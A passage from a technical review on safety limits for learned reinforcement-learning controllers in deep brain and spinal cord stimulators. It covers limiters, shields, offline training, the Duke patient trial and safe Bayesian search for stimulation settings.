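If the policy repeats its request every two seconds, the device reaches 3.5 mA on the fifth step, eight seconds after the first. Beta power may fall during that time, and the policy may lower its request before the current reaches the limit.

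The order of the checks matters when the clinician has just changed the range. If the clinician lowers the upper limit to 2.8 mA while the device is delivering 3.0 mA, checking the range and then the speed gives 2.9 mA, which is above the new limit. Checking the speed first gives 2.8 mA. A sudden drop of 0.2 mA seems better than continuing a dose the clinician has just withdrawn, so the range check should come last.

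A speed limit also slows reductions in current. At 0.1 mA every two seconds, a drop from 3.5 to 2.0 mA takes 30 seconds, which is a long time for someone whose face is pulling. The limiter could allow faster decreases than increases, although a large drop might bring tremor back. The patient's stop control should bypass the speed limit.

Even with both limits in place, the policy could move the current up and down by 0.1 mA at every step. If that bothers the patient, the envelope can also cap the number of reversals per minute.

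### When limits depend on each other

Clipping handles each setting separately, so it misses unsafe combinations. In the earlier example, pulse widths range from 60 to 90 µs and charge is capped at 0.21 µC per pulse. If the policy outputs 3.4 mA at 80 µs, clipping changes neither value because each is within its own range, but the charge is 0.272 µC, about 30% above the cap.

Projection replaces such a request with the closest permitted combination. If I is the amplitude in milliamperes and w is the pulse width in microseconds, the limiter searches the permitted combinations for the one that minimises

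((I − 3.4) / 1.5)² + ((w − 80) / 30)²

Dividing by the widths of the two approved ranges puts milliamperes and microseconds on a common scale. The result is about 2.9 mA at 72 µs. On a device with a few hundred permitted combinations, the limiter can find it by comparing the request with each one.

Which setting is closest depends on that choice of scale. A designer who wanted to preserve the pulse width would deliver 2.6 mA at 80 µs, while one who wanted to preserve the amplitude would deliver 3.4 mA at 61 µs. Projection guarantees only that the delivered setting satisfies the specified limits. All these combinations respect the charge limit, but the clinician may have tested none of them.

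Projection also tends to leave the device exactly on the boundary of the permitted region. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods with formal guarantees, suggests that researchers try projecting to a point slightly inside the boundary instead.

A more ambitious form of projection limits the predicted effect of an action. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a method by Dalal and colleagues that makes the smallest adjustment to an action needed to keep the predicted next state within safety bounds. In a stimulator, this method could limit the predicted severity of involuntary movements. However, the limiter can only estimate how a patient's brain will respond, whereas it can calculate charge exactly. A limit on predicted symptoms is therefore no more reliable than the model behind it, and should supplement the dose limit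 rather than replace it.

### Removing forbidden choices

Some policies choose from a list of settings by scoring each one. Masking removes the forbidden settings before the policy chooses, usually by setting their scores to minus infinity. The policy then selects the remaining setting with the highest score.

If the example patient is receiving 3.0 mA, the speed limit permits only 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 mA. Suppose the policy scores 3.5 mA highest overall and 2.9 mA highest among the three permitted amplitudes. Masking then delivers 2.9 mA, whereas clipping delivers 3.1 mA, the permitted amplitude closest to 3.5 mA. Masking makes more use of the policy's scores, which helps only if the scores for nearby settings are accurate.

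Masking suits a short list of combinations that the clinician has tested, because it never produces a setting that falls between them. The bandit design by Gupta and colleagues already chooses from such a list, so a mask would be easy to add. The list needs a default so that at least one setting remains available, even when the clinician has just withdrawn the current one.

According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have used masking mainly in games and simple grid worlds. In the survey's benchmarks, replacement, which substitutes a safe action for a forbidden one, performed better than masking or projection. Those benchmarks were general control problems, so the ranking is a weak guide for a medical device, where predictability may matter more than a policy's score.

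### Penalties and limits on expected cost

Engineers can also discourage violations during training by subtracting a penalty from the reward. A constrained Markov decision process makes this more precise. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem, with its states, actions and rewards. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

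Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and cₜ is the cost, for example 1 if the amplitude exceeds 3.5 mA and 0 otherwise. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. E denotes an average over all possible outcomes, and d is the budget. Training usually converts the constraint into a penalty on cost that grows while the policy is over budget and shrinks while it is under.

The weakness of an average limit is that it doesn't restrict how violations are distributed over time. A controller that decides every two seconds makes 43,200 decisions a day. If the budget allows violations in 1% of steps, the patient could spend more than 14 minutes a day above the approved maximum, possibly in one stretch. A policy could also meet the budget by staying within the limit for 99 days and exceeding it for the whole of the hundredth.

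In theory, setting the budget to zero solves this, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations never happen. But training estimates the average from limited data, so a state missing from that data could still produce a violation.

Constraints on expected cost work better for goals with no sharp boundary, such as keeping the daily charge low or limiting the hours spent near the top of the range. An implant should keep its hard limits permanently, although *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* suggests enforcing such limits early in training and gradually lifting them as the policy learns to respect the constraints. The limiter adds almost no overhead, and it protects the patient in the cases that training missed.

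### Shields and the Simplex design

A shield monitors the situation and blocks any action that would break a formally defined safety rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shielding as a widely studied theoretical approach and presents tools to make it more practical. A limiter that only clips is about the simplest shield, and more capable ones check several steps ahead.

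The shield needs to look ahead when a rule involves time. Suppose the example patient tolerates amplitudes above 3.3 mA for no more than 60 seconds at a time. With a speed limit of 0.1 mA every two seconds, the device needs two steps to come down from 3.5 to 3.3 mA, so the shield has to start lowering the current by the 58th second. If it waited until the minute was up, it would have to break either the time limit or the speed limit.

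This shield's model contains only the present amplitude and a timer, so its predictions are exact. A shield against involuntary movements would need a model of the patient's brain. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* notes that simplifying a realistic environment while preserving the safety guarantee takes considerable expertise. Shields can also make a policy too cautious, because the policy never operates in the part of the range that the shield blocks.

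The Simplex design, from control engineering, uses two complete controllers. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, well-tested one is ready to take over. A separate decision module switches to the simple controller before the complex one can put the system in a state that the simple one could not recover from.

For the example patient, the learned policy would be the complex controller, and fixed stimulation at 3.0 mA would be the simple one. The decision module might switch to fixed stimulation after the policy has selected currents above 3.5 mA for a full minute. Clipping alone would keep stimulation at 3.5 mA for as long as the policy kept selecting higher currents.

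The simple controller should not depend on the same signal as the policy. A dual-threshold rule is simple and familiar, but it also uses beta power, so interference from the heart could cause errors in both controllers at once. Fixed stimulation avoids this problem because it does not use the signal.

Deciding when to switch is harder. Aircraft engineers can calculate the conditions from which a simple autopilot will recover, but nobody can do the same for Parkinson's disease. Switching too late would usually cause discomfort or hours of poor movement, and a fall during that time could seriously injure the patient.

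Marks and colleagues propose a similar separation for future stimulators. One layer would contain the output bounds, fallback modes and signal-quality checks, and another would contain the artificial intelligence. They say manufacturers could then update the intelligent layer without jeopardising the certification of the base device. Several of the authors work for manufacturers, who would benefit from this, but the safety argument does not depend on that benefit. The proposal is still untested in practice because no FDA-approved device runs artificial intelligence on the implanted pulse generator.

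### Recording what the device delivered

With a limiter in place, every decision has a requested setting and a delivered setting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two, and in its equations the environment responds only to the corrected action. Training data for a stimulator also need to distinguish the requested setting from the delivered one.

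In the worked step above, the policy requested 4.1 mA and the device delivered 3.1 mA. If beta power then falls and the record contains only the request, training will link the improvement to a dose the patient never received. A researcher who used the same record to estimate how beta responds to current would overstate the current at this step by 1.0 mA. Any energy penalty in the reward should also use the delivered amplitude.

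Storing only the request is defensible if the limiter never changes, because training can then treat the limiter as part of the patient. A request for 4.1 mA from a present amplitude of 3.0 mA always leads to 3.1 mA, so the data are consistent as long as the policy's state includes the present amplitude. But when clinicians change the upper limit or the permitted step, the old requests were recorded under a limiter that no longer exists, while the delivered amplitudes remain valid.

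The policy's original request is still worth keeping because it shows what the policy would have done without the limiter. Repeated differences between the requested and corrected values may be a reason for clinical review. A useful log would also record which limit caused each correction and which version of the range was in force.

Some training methods lower the reward whenever the limiter corrects a request, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls an adaption penalty. The policy then learns to request permitted settings. But if a progressive disease leaves the patient needing more than 3.5 mA, a heavily penalised policy may stop requesting it, and the log will show nothing unusual.

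The delivered setting can differ from the limiter's output. A current-controlled stimulator has a maximum voltage, and driving 3.5 mA through 3,000 ohms requires 10.5 volts. If the device cannot supply that voltage, the patient receives less current than the limiter allowed. The log should therefore include the measured current when the hardware can measure it.

### Where the limiter should run

A research policy may run on a tablet that sends settings to the implant by radio. The tablet is the easiest place to put the limiter, but it should not hold the only copy. If the tablet crashes or the link drops, the limiter can no longer act, and an implant without its own safeguards may keep the last setting it received, such as 3.5 mA.

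A delay between the tablet and the implant can make a permitted change too large. Suppose the tablet calculates that 3.1 mA is one permitted step above the present 3.0 mA. Before the message arrives, the patient uses the handheld programmer to lower the amplitude to 2.5 mA. The implant then jumps by 0.6 mA, six times the permitted change, even though the tablet's calculation was correct when it was made. Only the implant has the true amplitude at the moment of the change, so the speed check belongs there. A check in the implant would also catch a software error that turned 3.1 mA into 31 mA.

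Checking the policy's output takes little memory or computing power. The earlier example has 384 combinations of amplitude, pulse width and frequency, and marking each as permitted or forbidden takes one bit, for a total of 48 bytes. An implant too limited to run a policy the size of Duke's could still check every setting that policy selects.

An implanted limiter keeps working if the tablet or the radio link fails, but its code may contain an error, which testing should look for, or the clinician may enter the wrong limits. It also loses its independence if the policy's software can rewrite the limits, so only the clinician's programmer should be able to change them.

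The tablet can hold a second copy of the limits so that it doesn't send requests the implant will refuse. If the implant refuses one anyway, the two copies probably disagree, which is a useful sign of a fault. Marks and colleagues divide computing in general in a similar way. They want the implant or another local device to interpret signals in real time for safety-critical tasks, and remote computers to do slower work, such as retraining a model.

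### How existing stimulators layer their limits

NeuroPace's seizure-triggered stimulator has several limits that act on different timescales. According to NeuroPace's *RNS® System Programming Manual* (2026), the programmer estimates charge density from the current, pulse width and area of the smaller electrode, and offers the clinician only combinations of settings that keep it below 25 µC/cm². This is masking applied to the clinician's choices, and it is stricter than the warning on Abbott's programmer.

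The external programmer applies the charge limit. That is reasonable here because the implant's automatic rule changes neither the current nor the pulse width. If a learned policy could change either one between visits, the implant itself would need to apply the limit.

Other limits control how often the device stimulates. Marks and colleagues explain that it delivers at most five therapies, of one or two bursts each, during a single detection. It then waits for that detection to end and a new one to begin. The clinician also sets the maximum number of episodes the device will treat in a day. If the clinician chose 500 episodes, with two 100-millisecond bursts per therapy, the patient could receive at most 500 seconds of stimulation a day, a cap that limits on individual pulses could not guarantee.

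A patient who reaches the daily cap early gets no more treatment until the count resets. For Parkinson's disease, a similar cap on time near the upper limit should reduce the current to a lower therapeutic level rather than switch it off.

One optional feature adjusts the stimulation frequency to match the rhythm of the detected brain activity. If the calculated frequency is outside the clinician's minimum and maximum, the device uses a default frequency rather than the nearest limit. For example, with a maximum of 150 Hz and a default of 100 Hz, the device delivers a calculated 149 Hz unchanged but replaces 151 Hz with 100 Hz. An out-of-range value may well come from a bad measurement, and in that case a setting the clinician chose in advance is safer than the extreme of the range. Only four people in the device's main trial used this feature, so human experience with it is limited.

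Newronika's adaptive stimulator builds the range into the control rule. Isaias, Caffi and colleagues (2024), in *Case report*, describe a rule that changes the current in proportion to beta amplitude between a minimum and a maximum. If b is the measured beta amplitude, b₁ and b₂ are its programmed limits, and A₁ and A₂ are the approved currents, then between those limits

A = A₁ + (A₂ − A₁) × (b − b₁) / (b₂ − b₁)

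Below b₁ the device delivers A₁, and above b₂ it delivers A₂. The frequency and pulse width never change. The patient in the report had stimulation ranges of 3.0 to 4.0 mA on the right and 3.5 to 4.5 mA on the left. Over ten days, the device was at its minimum for 13% of the patient's waking time and at its maximum for 18%, so reaching a limit was a normal part of treatment and not a sign of failure.

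The device updates the current once a minute, using an average of beta that gives most weight to roughly the last 50 seconds. Averaging slows the response but does not strictly limit how much the current can change at each update. If beta jumps suddenly, the average moves about 70% of the way to the new level within a minute, so a large enough jump could move the current across its whole range in one update. A learned policy would therefore also need an explicit limit on how fast the current can change.

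Caffi, Romito and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive vs. Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation*, report on a second patient, whose ranges were 2.6 to 3.9 mA on the left and 2.6 to 3.0 mA on the right. A signal from the left side controlled stimulation on both sides. Because each side had its own limits, an error in that signal could move the current on the right by at most 0.4 mA. Both patients did better on adaptive than on continuous stimulation, but two case reports of a programmed rule provide little evidence of how well the limits would contain a learned policy.

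Some spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain adjust much faster. After a pulse, they measure the evoked compound action potential, the combined electrical response of the nerve fibres that the pulse activated. They then change the next pulse to keep that response near a target. Marks and colleagues report that the clinician and patient agree on the stimulation limits and that the device then runs without continuous supervision.

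In spinal cord stimulation, limiting the controller to slow changes in current could do harm. A cough briefly changes the distance between the electrode and the spinal cord, so a current that was comfortable can suddenly become too strong. If the device corrects the current quickly enough, the patient may feel no discomfort. The speed limit should therefore depend on how fast the body changes, and one that suits beta power in Parkinson's disease could be far too slow for the spinal cord.

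The upper current limit matters because the measured response can underestimate how many fibres are active. When the cord moves away from the electrodes, each pulse activates fewer fibres and the device picks up less of their response. A controller that raises the current until the measured response returns to its target can therefore activate more fibres than it did before the cord moved. If a wire to the recording contacts broke and the response vanished, a controller without other checks would raise the current to the limit.

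### A simulation with limits from outside the clinic

The limits in computer studies often have little to do with patients. In *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a simulation of a rat brain with features of Parkinson's disease. At each step, the policy lowers, holds or raises the frequency, pulse width and amplitude. The table compares the policy's limits with the example patient's approved settings.

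| Setting | Policy's range | Main reasons given | Example patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0–180 Hz | Upper end of usual treatment | 130 Hz |
| Pulse width | 60–400 µs | Response of nerve fibres; battery life | 60 µs |
| Amplitude | 0–250 µA | Capacity of low-power chips; charge density | 2,000–3,500 µA |

The highest permitted amplitude is one-twelfth of the example patient's usual 3.0 mA. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their currents are roughly a tenth of clinical ones. The frequency and pulse-width ranges are much wider than a cautious clinician would approve for this patient. The three ranges apply separately, with no joint limit on charge.

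The researchers trained three types of neural network with the same limits and the same reward for low beta power and low energy use. An ordinary network lowered the amplitude to the bottom of its range and stopped treating the disease. A recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, held every setting at its maximum and used 50.6% more energy than continuous stimulation. A spiking network, which communicates in brief pulses as neurons do, suppressed beta power with 80% less charge than continuous stimulation.

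No network exceeded its limits, yet two of the three produced either no useful treatment or the largest possible dose. A minimum amplitude above zero would have prevented the loss of treatment. A joint charge limit would have prevented the maximum dose, which the energy penalty was too weak to prevent. The recurrent network's settings yielded about 90% as much reward per step as the spiking network's, based on the published reward formula and assuming simple rectangular pulses.

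The limits also shaped the successful policy. The spiking network kept the frequency at its 180 Hz maximum and the pulse width at its 60 µs minimum, and varied only the amplitude, between about 200 and 230 µA. Continuous stimulation in the same test used 300 µs pulses at 130 Hz and 300 µA, a current outside the policy's allowed range. The shorter pulse accounts for almost all of the 80% saving, because the effects of the higher frequency and lower amplitude nearly cancel out. With a minimum pulse width of 90 µs, the same policy would have saved about 70%. The comparison comes from a single 50-second simulated run.

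The study's training records store the step the policy chose, not the resulting setting. At 180 Hz, choosing to raise the frequency has the same effect as choosing to hold it, so identical stimulation can appear in the records under two labels. The network's input contains only brain activity, with no direct measure of the current settings, which makes the ambiguity harder to resolve.

A compressed version of the spiking network ran on a low-power chip at 0.52 milliwatts and took about a third of a second per decision. This bench result suggests that a learned policy could eventually run inside an implant, but the implant would still need a separate limiter. When the researchers cut off the network's input, it stopped stimulating, which was within the permitted range because the minimum was zero.

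## Training a policy without unsafe exploration

A reinforcement-learning policy improves by trying settings and scoring the results, a process called exploration. In a patient, a bad setting may bring back a disabling tremor or cause involuntary movements. A limiter keeps every trial inside the approved range, but some settings in that range may still be unsuitable for the patient at that moment.

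*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* notes that reinforcement learning often needs millions of interactions. At one decision every two seconds, a million decisions would take about 23 days of uninterrupted stimulation. Developers can do most of this trial and error in a simulator, train the policy on recordings of earlier treatment, or let it explore in small steps in the patient.

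Of the studies in this section, only the Duke trial tested a learned policy in people, and it had four patients. The others used simulations, bench tests or rodents, or had software search for a good fixed setting in patients.

### Training in a simulator

Researchers trained most published policies for deep brain stimulation in a computer model of the basal ganglia, where a policy can try any dose without hurting anyone. The model calculates the voltage of individual neurons from the currents through their membranes, and researchers simulate Parkinson's disease by altering some of those currents. The policy picks a stimulation setting, the model calculates how the neurons respond, and the software converts the response into beta power and a reward.

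Training a policy in a simulated brain sacrifices realism. One widely used simulation has only ten neurons in each brain region, far too few to represent a particular patient. It calculates neural activity but not slurred speech or tingling, so training on it gives a policy no information about those side effects.

Some simulated policies also rely on measurements that, as Gupta and colleagues point out, current implants cannot make. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Learning-based Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers* (2022), Gao, Schmidt and colleagues used one of these as an input to their policies: the error index, the share of neurons in the thalamus that respond wrongly to signals from the cortex. The same paper shows that steady stimulation at 180 hertz can push simulated beta power below the level in a healthy brain, which a reward that always favours lower beta would count as an improvement.

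One response to the shortage of patient data is to learn more from each trial. SEA-DBS, the method in the *Sample-Efficient* paper, does this in two ways, both tested only in simulation. Its policy decides at each step whether to deliver a pulse. A second network learns to predict the reward, and training adds this prediction to the measured reward. The method also adds random noise to the policy's preference between pulse and no pulse, and reduces the noise as training progresses. The paper reports that SEA-DBS learned faster and suppressed beta activity more than a standard method.

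The SEA-DBS reward depends on the average beta power b over a short window:

- if b is below 0.35, the reward is (10 × (b − 0.35))²;
- otherwise, the reward is −(10 × (b − 0.35))².

An average of 0.25 therefore scores 1, and an average of 0.15 scores 4. The formula has no penalty for delivering a pulse, so if pulses always lowered beta in the model, the highest-scoring policy would deliver one at every opportunity. This is an inference from the formula, not a reported result, but it shows why a method that learns quickly still needs a well-chosen reward. Faster learning exposes a patient to fewer bad settings but does not make any single trial safer.

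A simulator is still useful for discarding poor designs. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the networks that switched treatment off or held it at maximum failed in simulation, without harming a patient.

### Learning from recorded treatment

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on stored records, with no patient present. Each record holds the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The records can come from any controller, including a clinician's fixed setting, but records from a fixed setting are of little use for training because they contain no alternative to compare it with.

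The Duke group used an actor-critic method, which trains two networks. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Training moves its estimate towards

r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the action the policy would choose there, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The actor is the policy itself, and training adjusts it towards the actions that the critic rates highest.

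This method has trouble with actions missing from the records. Suppose a patient's records include only actions from 0.5 to 1, and beta stayed low throughout that range. Under the Duke reward, the scores run from −0.30 at full amplitude to −0.15 at half. A critic that extends this trend downwards will predict a score of 0, the best possible, for no stimulation, so training would push the policy towards the part of the range with no data. But beta might rise at an action of 0.3, in which case no stimulation would score −1.

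Some methods counter this by lowering the critic's estimate for actions that are rare in the records. Gao and colleagues mention one of these methods, conservative Q-learning, but chose a standard actor-critic method because such methods tend to learn faster and update less erratically. A simpler protection is to confine the policy to the range of actions in the records.

### How the Duke group trained its policies

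The four patients had a Medtronic research implant, the Summit RC+S, with leads in the subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus. The implant stimulated both structures and recorded beta activity from the subthalamic nucleus. It sent its recordings by Bluetooth to a tablet, which ran the policy and returned a new amplitude every two seconds. The policy could not change frequency or pulse width.

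The earliest training data came from a controller that picked amplitudes uniformly at random between B and 1, where 1 is the clinician's usual amplitude and B is a floor set for the patient's safety and comfort. The paper does not give the value of B. Once the learned policies clearly outperformed random stimulation, the researchers added recordings made under those policies to the training data.

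Patients came about once a month, and the work followed a cycle:

1. During a visit, the researchers tested two to four policies in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes. They placed a session of continuous stimulation between any two policy sessions.
2. They added the new recordings to that patient's own dataset.
3. Before the next visit, they fine-tuned the best policies or trained new ones from scratch.
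4. They estimated how well each candidate would perform and chose which ones to test.

The researchers wanted the data to include the variation in the patients' medication and activity so that the policy would suit more than one condition.

The reward subtracts 0.3 for full amplitude and 1 for high beta, which sets the trade-off between current and beta. Raising the dose from 60% to 100% of the usual amplitude adds 0.12 to the penalty, so for a single step it increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of low beta by more than 12 percentage points. Full stimulation has to raise that chance by more than 30 points to beat no stimulation. A clinician might want the higher dose for a much smaller gain, and the formula includes no clinical reason for this trade-off.

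The researchers also distilled each policy by training a much smaller copy to reproduce the original's outputs on recorded states and slightly altered versions of them. The copy needs 410 multiplications per decision instead of more than 120,000. This cut the average computing time on the tablet only from 4.8 to 3.0 milliseconds, but the reduction matters more in an implant, which has far less computing power. A copy that matches well on average can still differ from the original in an unusual state, so it needs its own evaluation. The Duke group tested both versions in patients.

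### Choosing which policies to test

The researchers could not try every candidate policy because visits were a month apart and each included only a few short sessions. Off-policy evaluation uses data recorded under other policies to estimate how a new one would perform. Gao, Schmidt and colleagues add that a physician has to approve each new controller before a trial, which is another reason to estimate its performance in advance.

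The classic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded sessions that the new policy would have been likely to produce. It becomes unstable over long sessions because the weights for each decision are multiplied together. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to make each recorded choice, a five-minute session of 150 decisions gets a weight of 1.1¹⁵⁰, or about 1.6 million, and can dominate the estimate.

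The Duke group instead trained a model of each patient on that patient's records, then ran each candidate policy in the model many times and averaged the returns. The model is in effect a personal simulator, but it predicts only the measurements in the records.

The evaluation also counted the once-per-session measures that the training reward left out. The researchers combined the speed of opening and closing a hand, a satisfaction score from 1 to 10, and the share of the session with at least mild tremor into a final reward:

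r_end = C₂ × grasp rate + C₃ × satisfaction − C₄ × tremor

All three constants were 10 for three patients and 25 for the fourth, whose symptoms were subtle. With a constant of 10, one more point on the patient's own satisfaction scale adds as much to the return as keeping beta low for ten steps, or about 20 seconds, near the start of the session. The choice of constants can therefore change which policy ranks first.

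The researchers checked the estimates against the returns that six policies per patient achieved in the clinic. Their model generally ranked the policies more accurately than two methods based on importance sampling, and its top-ranked policy had a return closer to the best available. Its errors in estimating returns were no worse than those of the other two methods.

These results support using the method to decide what to test first. They don't show that the chosen policy is safe, because the estimate is an average. A policy that does well for most of a session and leaves the patient shaking for one minute could still rank highest. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate also introduces bias, because the model has often overestimated that policy's performance. A safer procedure would examine the worst simulated sessions as well as the average, and reject any policy that often chooses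 actions that are rare in the records.

### What happened in the four patients

The learned policies used 20 to 55% less stimulation energy than continuous stimulation, a statistically significant saving in every patient. Some saving was almost inevitable, because the policies could match the clinician's amplitude but never exceed it. The trial did not test a fixed lower dose, such as 70% of the usual amplitude, so it cannot show whether the policies' timing helped or whether these patients could have managed on less current for a short time.

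The energy figure also covers only the stimulation. In a separate test, the whole system ran for 227 minutes with the full policy, 220 with the small one and 247 with a random controller before either the tablet or the implant reached 10% charge. The policies did not drain the system much faster than the random controller, but with either policy it lasted under four hours, so it is still suitable only for use in a clinic.

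Most comparisons between the policies and continuous stimulation found no significant difference in beta power, hand movement, tremor or patient satisfaction. The researchers concluded that the policies worked no worse, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that two treatments are equivalent. In the first patient, the full-sized policy ran for 97 minutes in sessions of at least five minutes, which gives at most 19 satisfaction scores. A modest loss of benefit could easily go unnoticed in so few. To show equivalence, a trial would have to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, such as one point of satisfaction, and rule out anything larger.

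Beta power changed significantly in all four patients when the researchers switched stimulation off, and so did most of the other measures. The comparison could therefore detect a large failure, such as a total loss of treatment, at least over a few minutes.

The order of the sessions may have made the policies look more effective than they were. Slowness returns gradually, so a patient who began a 10-minute policy session straight after full-dose treatment may have moved well partly because of the earlier dose. This objection applies less to the tremor results.

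The trial capped stimulation at a dose each patient already tolerated, which is a strong protection against overstimulation. But unlike the random controller, the learned policy had no minimum dose, so it could choose doses lower than any in the random data. Such low doses were a risk for these patients. Gao and colleagues report that a very large tremor returned in one participant within seconds of low-amplitude stimulation, and that pronounced hand and jaw tremor returned in another just as quickly when the automatic controller lowered the amplitude.

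Clinical staff supervised every session and could respond. Applying the floor to the learned policy as well would have been easy, though it might have reduced the energy saving. The policy sessions totaled about 15 hours, too few to reveal uncommon harms.

### Cautious search in the patient

Some learning has to happen in the patient, because neither a simulator nor old records can show how that person will respond to an untested setting. Bayesian optimization is a method for finding a good setting in few trials. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the result of each setting and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. After each trial it updates the model and picks the next setting, balancing a high predicted result against the chance to learn more.

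An ordinary search is drawn to uncertain settings, including dangerous ones. A safe version also models the side effects, and there uncertainty counts against a setting. It tests a setting only if a cautious estimate of the side effects is acceptable:

predicted side effect + 2 × uncertainty ≤ limit

Suppose the example patient rates side effects from 0 to 10, and the clinician sets the limit at a rating of 3. The patient rates side effects at the usual 3.0 mA as 1. The table uses invented numbers to show what a model might predict.

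| Amplitude | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Cautious estimate | Allowed now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 mA | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 3.2 mA | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 3.3 mA | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | No |
| 3.4 mA | 1.7 | 1.3 | 4.3 | No |

The software tests 3.2 mA, and the patient reports 1.3, as predicted. The uncertainty at 3.3 mA might then fall to 0.5, which lowers the cautious estimate to 2.5 and allows the software to test that setting. The search moves outwards from tested settings in this way and stops where the cautious estimate reaches the limit.

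In *SAFE-OPT*, Cole, Connolly and colleagues (2024) tried this approach in rodents. Too much stimulation impaired the animals' performance in a spatial memory task, and the harmful amplitude differed between animals. The researchers first built a simulation with data from one group of animals and used it to choose the best version of the algorithm. They then ran that version in new animals and compared it with an ordinary Bayesian search.

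SAFE-OPT found a high amplitude that did not harm performance in about as many trials as the ordinary search, and it never selected an amplitude above the animal's own threshold. This is encouraging but does not give a violation rate for patients. Even after 100 tests without a violation, a true rate of about 3% would remain plausible. The task was also simpler than treatment, because the algorithm looked for the highest harmless amplitude and did not have to relieve a disease. In *Multi-objective data-driven optimization for improving deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, Connolly, Cole and colleagues used simulations based on recordings from patients' operations to study the harder problem of weighing benefit against side effects.

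Automated searches for a fixed setting have already been tried in patients. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* describes an algorithm that first expands the set of safe settings and then looks for the best one within it, and reports safe and effective use in patients with spinal cord stimulators. *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* describes a system that measures tremor with a smartwatch and changes the settings automatically. *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson’s disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) applies Bayesian optimization to rigidity. Tremor and rigidity suit such searches because they respond within about a minute. None of these systems learned a policy that changes the dose from moment to moment.

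### When the safety model is wrong

The search's safety depends on how accurately it models side effects. A Gaussian process normally assumes that neighbouring settings have similar effects. Suppose its cautious estimate of the side-effect score at 3.3 mA is 2.5, but at that setting the current reaches a nerve tract that controls the face, and the score jumps from 1.3 to 6. The software would test the setting, and the patient's face would pull before the model could correct its estimate.

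Side effects can also change with time. If the search runs before the patient's morning medication, it may mark 3.4 mA as safe, even though the same current causes involuntary movements an hour after the dose. Side effects that develop slowly cause a similar error, because the software may have moved to a higher amplitude before they appear.

Violations can occur even when the model is correct. A setting that only just meets a margin of two standard deviations has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit. Across 20 independent tests of such settings, the chance of at least one violation would be 37%. This is a worst case, since most tests lie further from the limit. Formal versions of the method use wider margins so that their guarantee covers the entire search, but it still depends on the model's assumptions.

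Noise can also keep a search from finding the best setting. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, simulated searches over amplitude and pulse width, each with up to 1,200 trials. Standard methods did not reliably find the best setting when the benefit was smaller than 0.3 standard deviations of the noise. In a human experiment the paper cites, stimulation shortened reaction times by only about 0.19 standard deviations. By the usual sample-size calculation, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two settings takes about 175 measurements of each.

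The searches that failed spent too many trials at the edges of the permitted region, where the model was least certain. In a patient, those edges are often the settings closest to causing harm. Changing the model to discourage sampling at the edges made the search work for effects as small as 0.1. However, the researchers gave the software the true safety boundary, so the simulations tested how noise affects the search for benefit, but not how often a search with a mistaken boundary would cause harm.

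An automated search therefore needs safeguards that do not depend on its model. The clinician's upper limit should stay in force, each step should be small, and someone should be with the patient whenever the software tests a new setting.

### Learning on the implant

Some researchers want the implant itself to learn. T3P, a bandit algorithm by Gupta and colleagues, needs no training beforehand. It does not predict how the brain will change from one moment to the next, so it needs little computing power. In simulation, T3P settled on a setting in under two minutes and suppressed beta better than neural-network policies while using less power. The group also ran it on two small microcontrollers and measured their energy use. This is bench evidence that the algorithm could fit in an implant, but it does not show how patients would respond.

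Two minutes is long enough for the algorithm to learn which setting lowers simulated beta, but too short for it to learn which one relieves the patient's slowness. During that time, the patient would also receive the settings that the algorithm tries and rejects.

How it picks those settings matters. One standard bandit rule that Gupta and colleagues describe chooses the setting with the highest value of

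average reward + c × √(log t / n)

where t is the number of trials so far, n is the number of trials of that setting, and c controls how much the rule explores. Suppose 3.0 mA has averaged −0.2 over 50 trials and 3.5 mA has averaged −0.5 over two. With c equal to 1, the values are about 0.08 and 0.91, so the rule picks 3.5 mA, largely because it has tried it so rarely. That is sensible for choosing advertisements, but in a patient a setting may be untested because the clinician had doubts about it. A mask that leaves only clinician-tested combinations would remove most of this danger.

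*In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* proposes continued training in live patients but offers no human evidence that this would be safe. Its "brain-on-chip" is a simulation, not living tissue.

### Freezing the policy or letting it learn

The best argument for continued learning is that patients change. Gupta and colleagues note that as Parkinson's disease progresses, patterns of brain activity shift and old training data go out of date. A frozen policy then stays the same until someone notices the problem, collects new data and retrains it. That would take about a month in the Duke arrangement and could take much longer in ordinary care, where visits are less frequent.

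Designers let a controller keep learning so that it can discover whether another setting has become better, but this requires it to keep exploring. If it tried a random setting in only 5% of its decisions, a patient would receive 2,160 random settings a day. Designers often reduce the exploration to zero over time, as Gupta and colleagues describe for one common rule. The patient then gets a steadier dose, but the controller stops discovering better settings.

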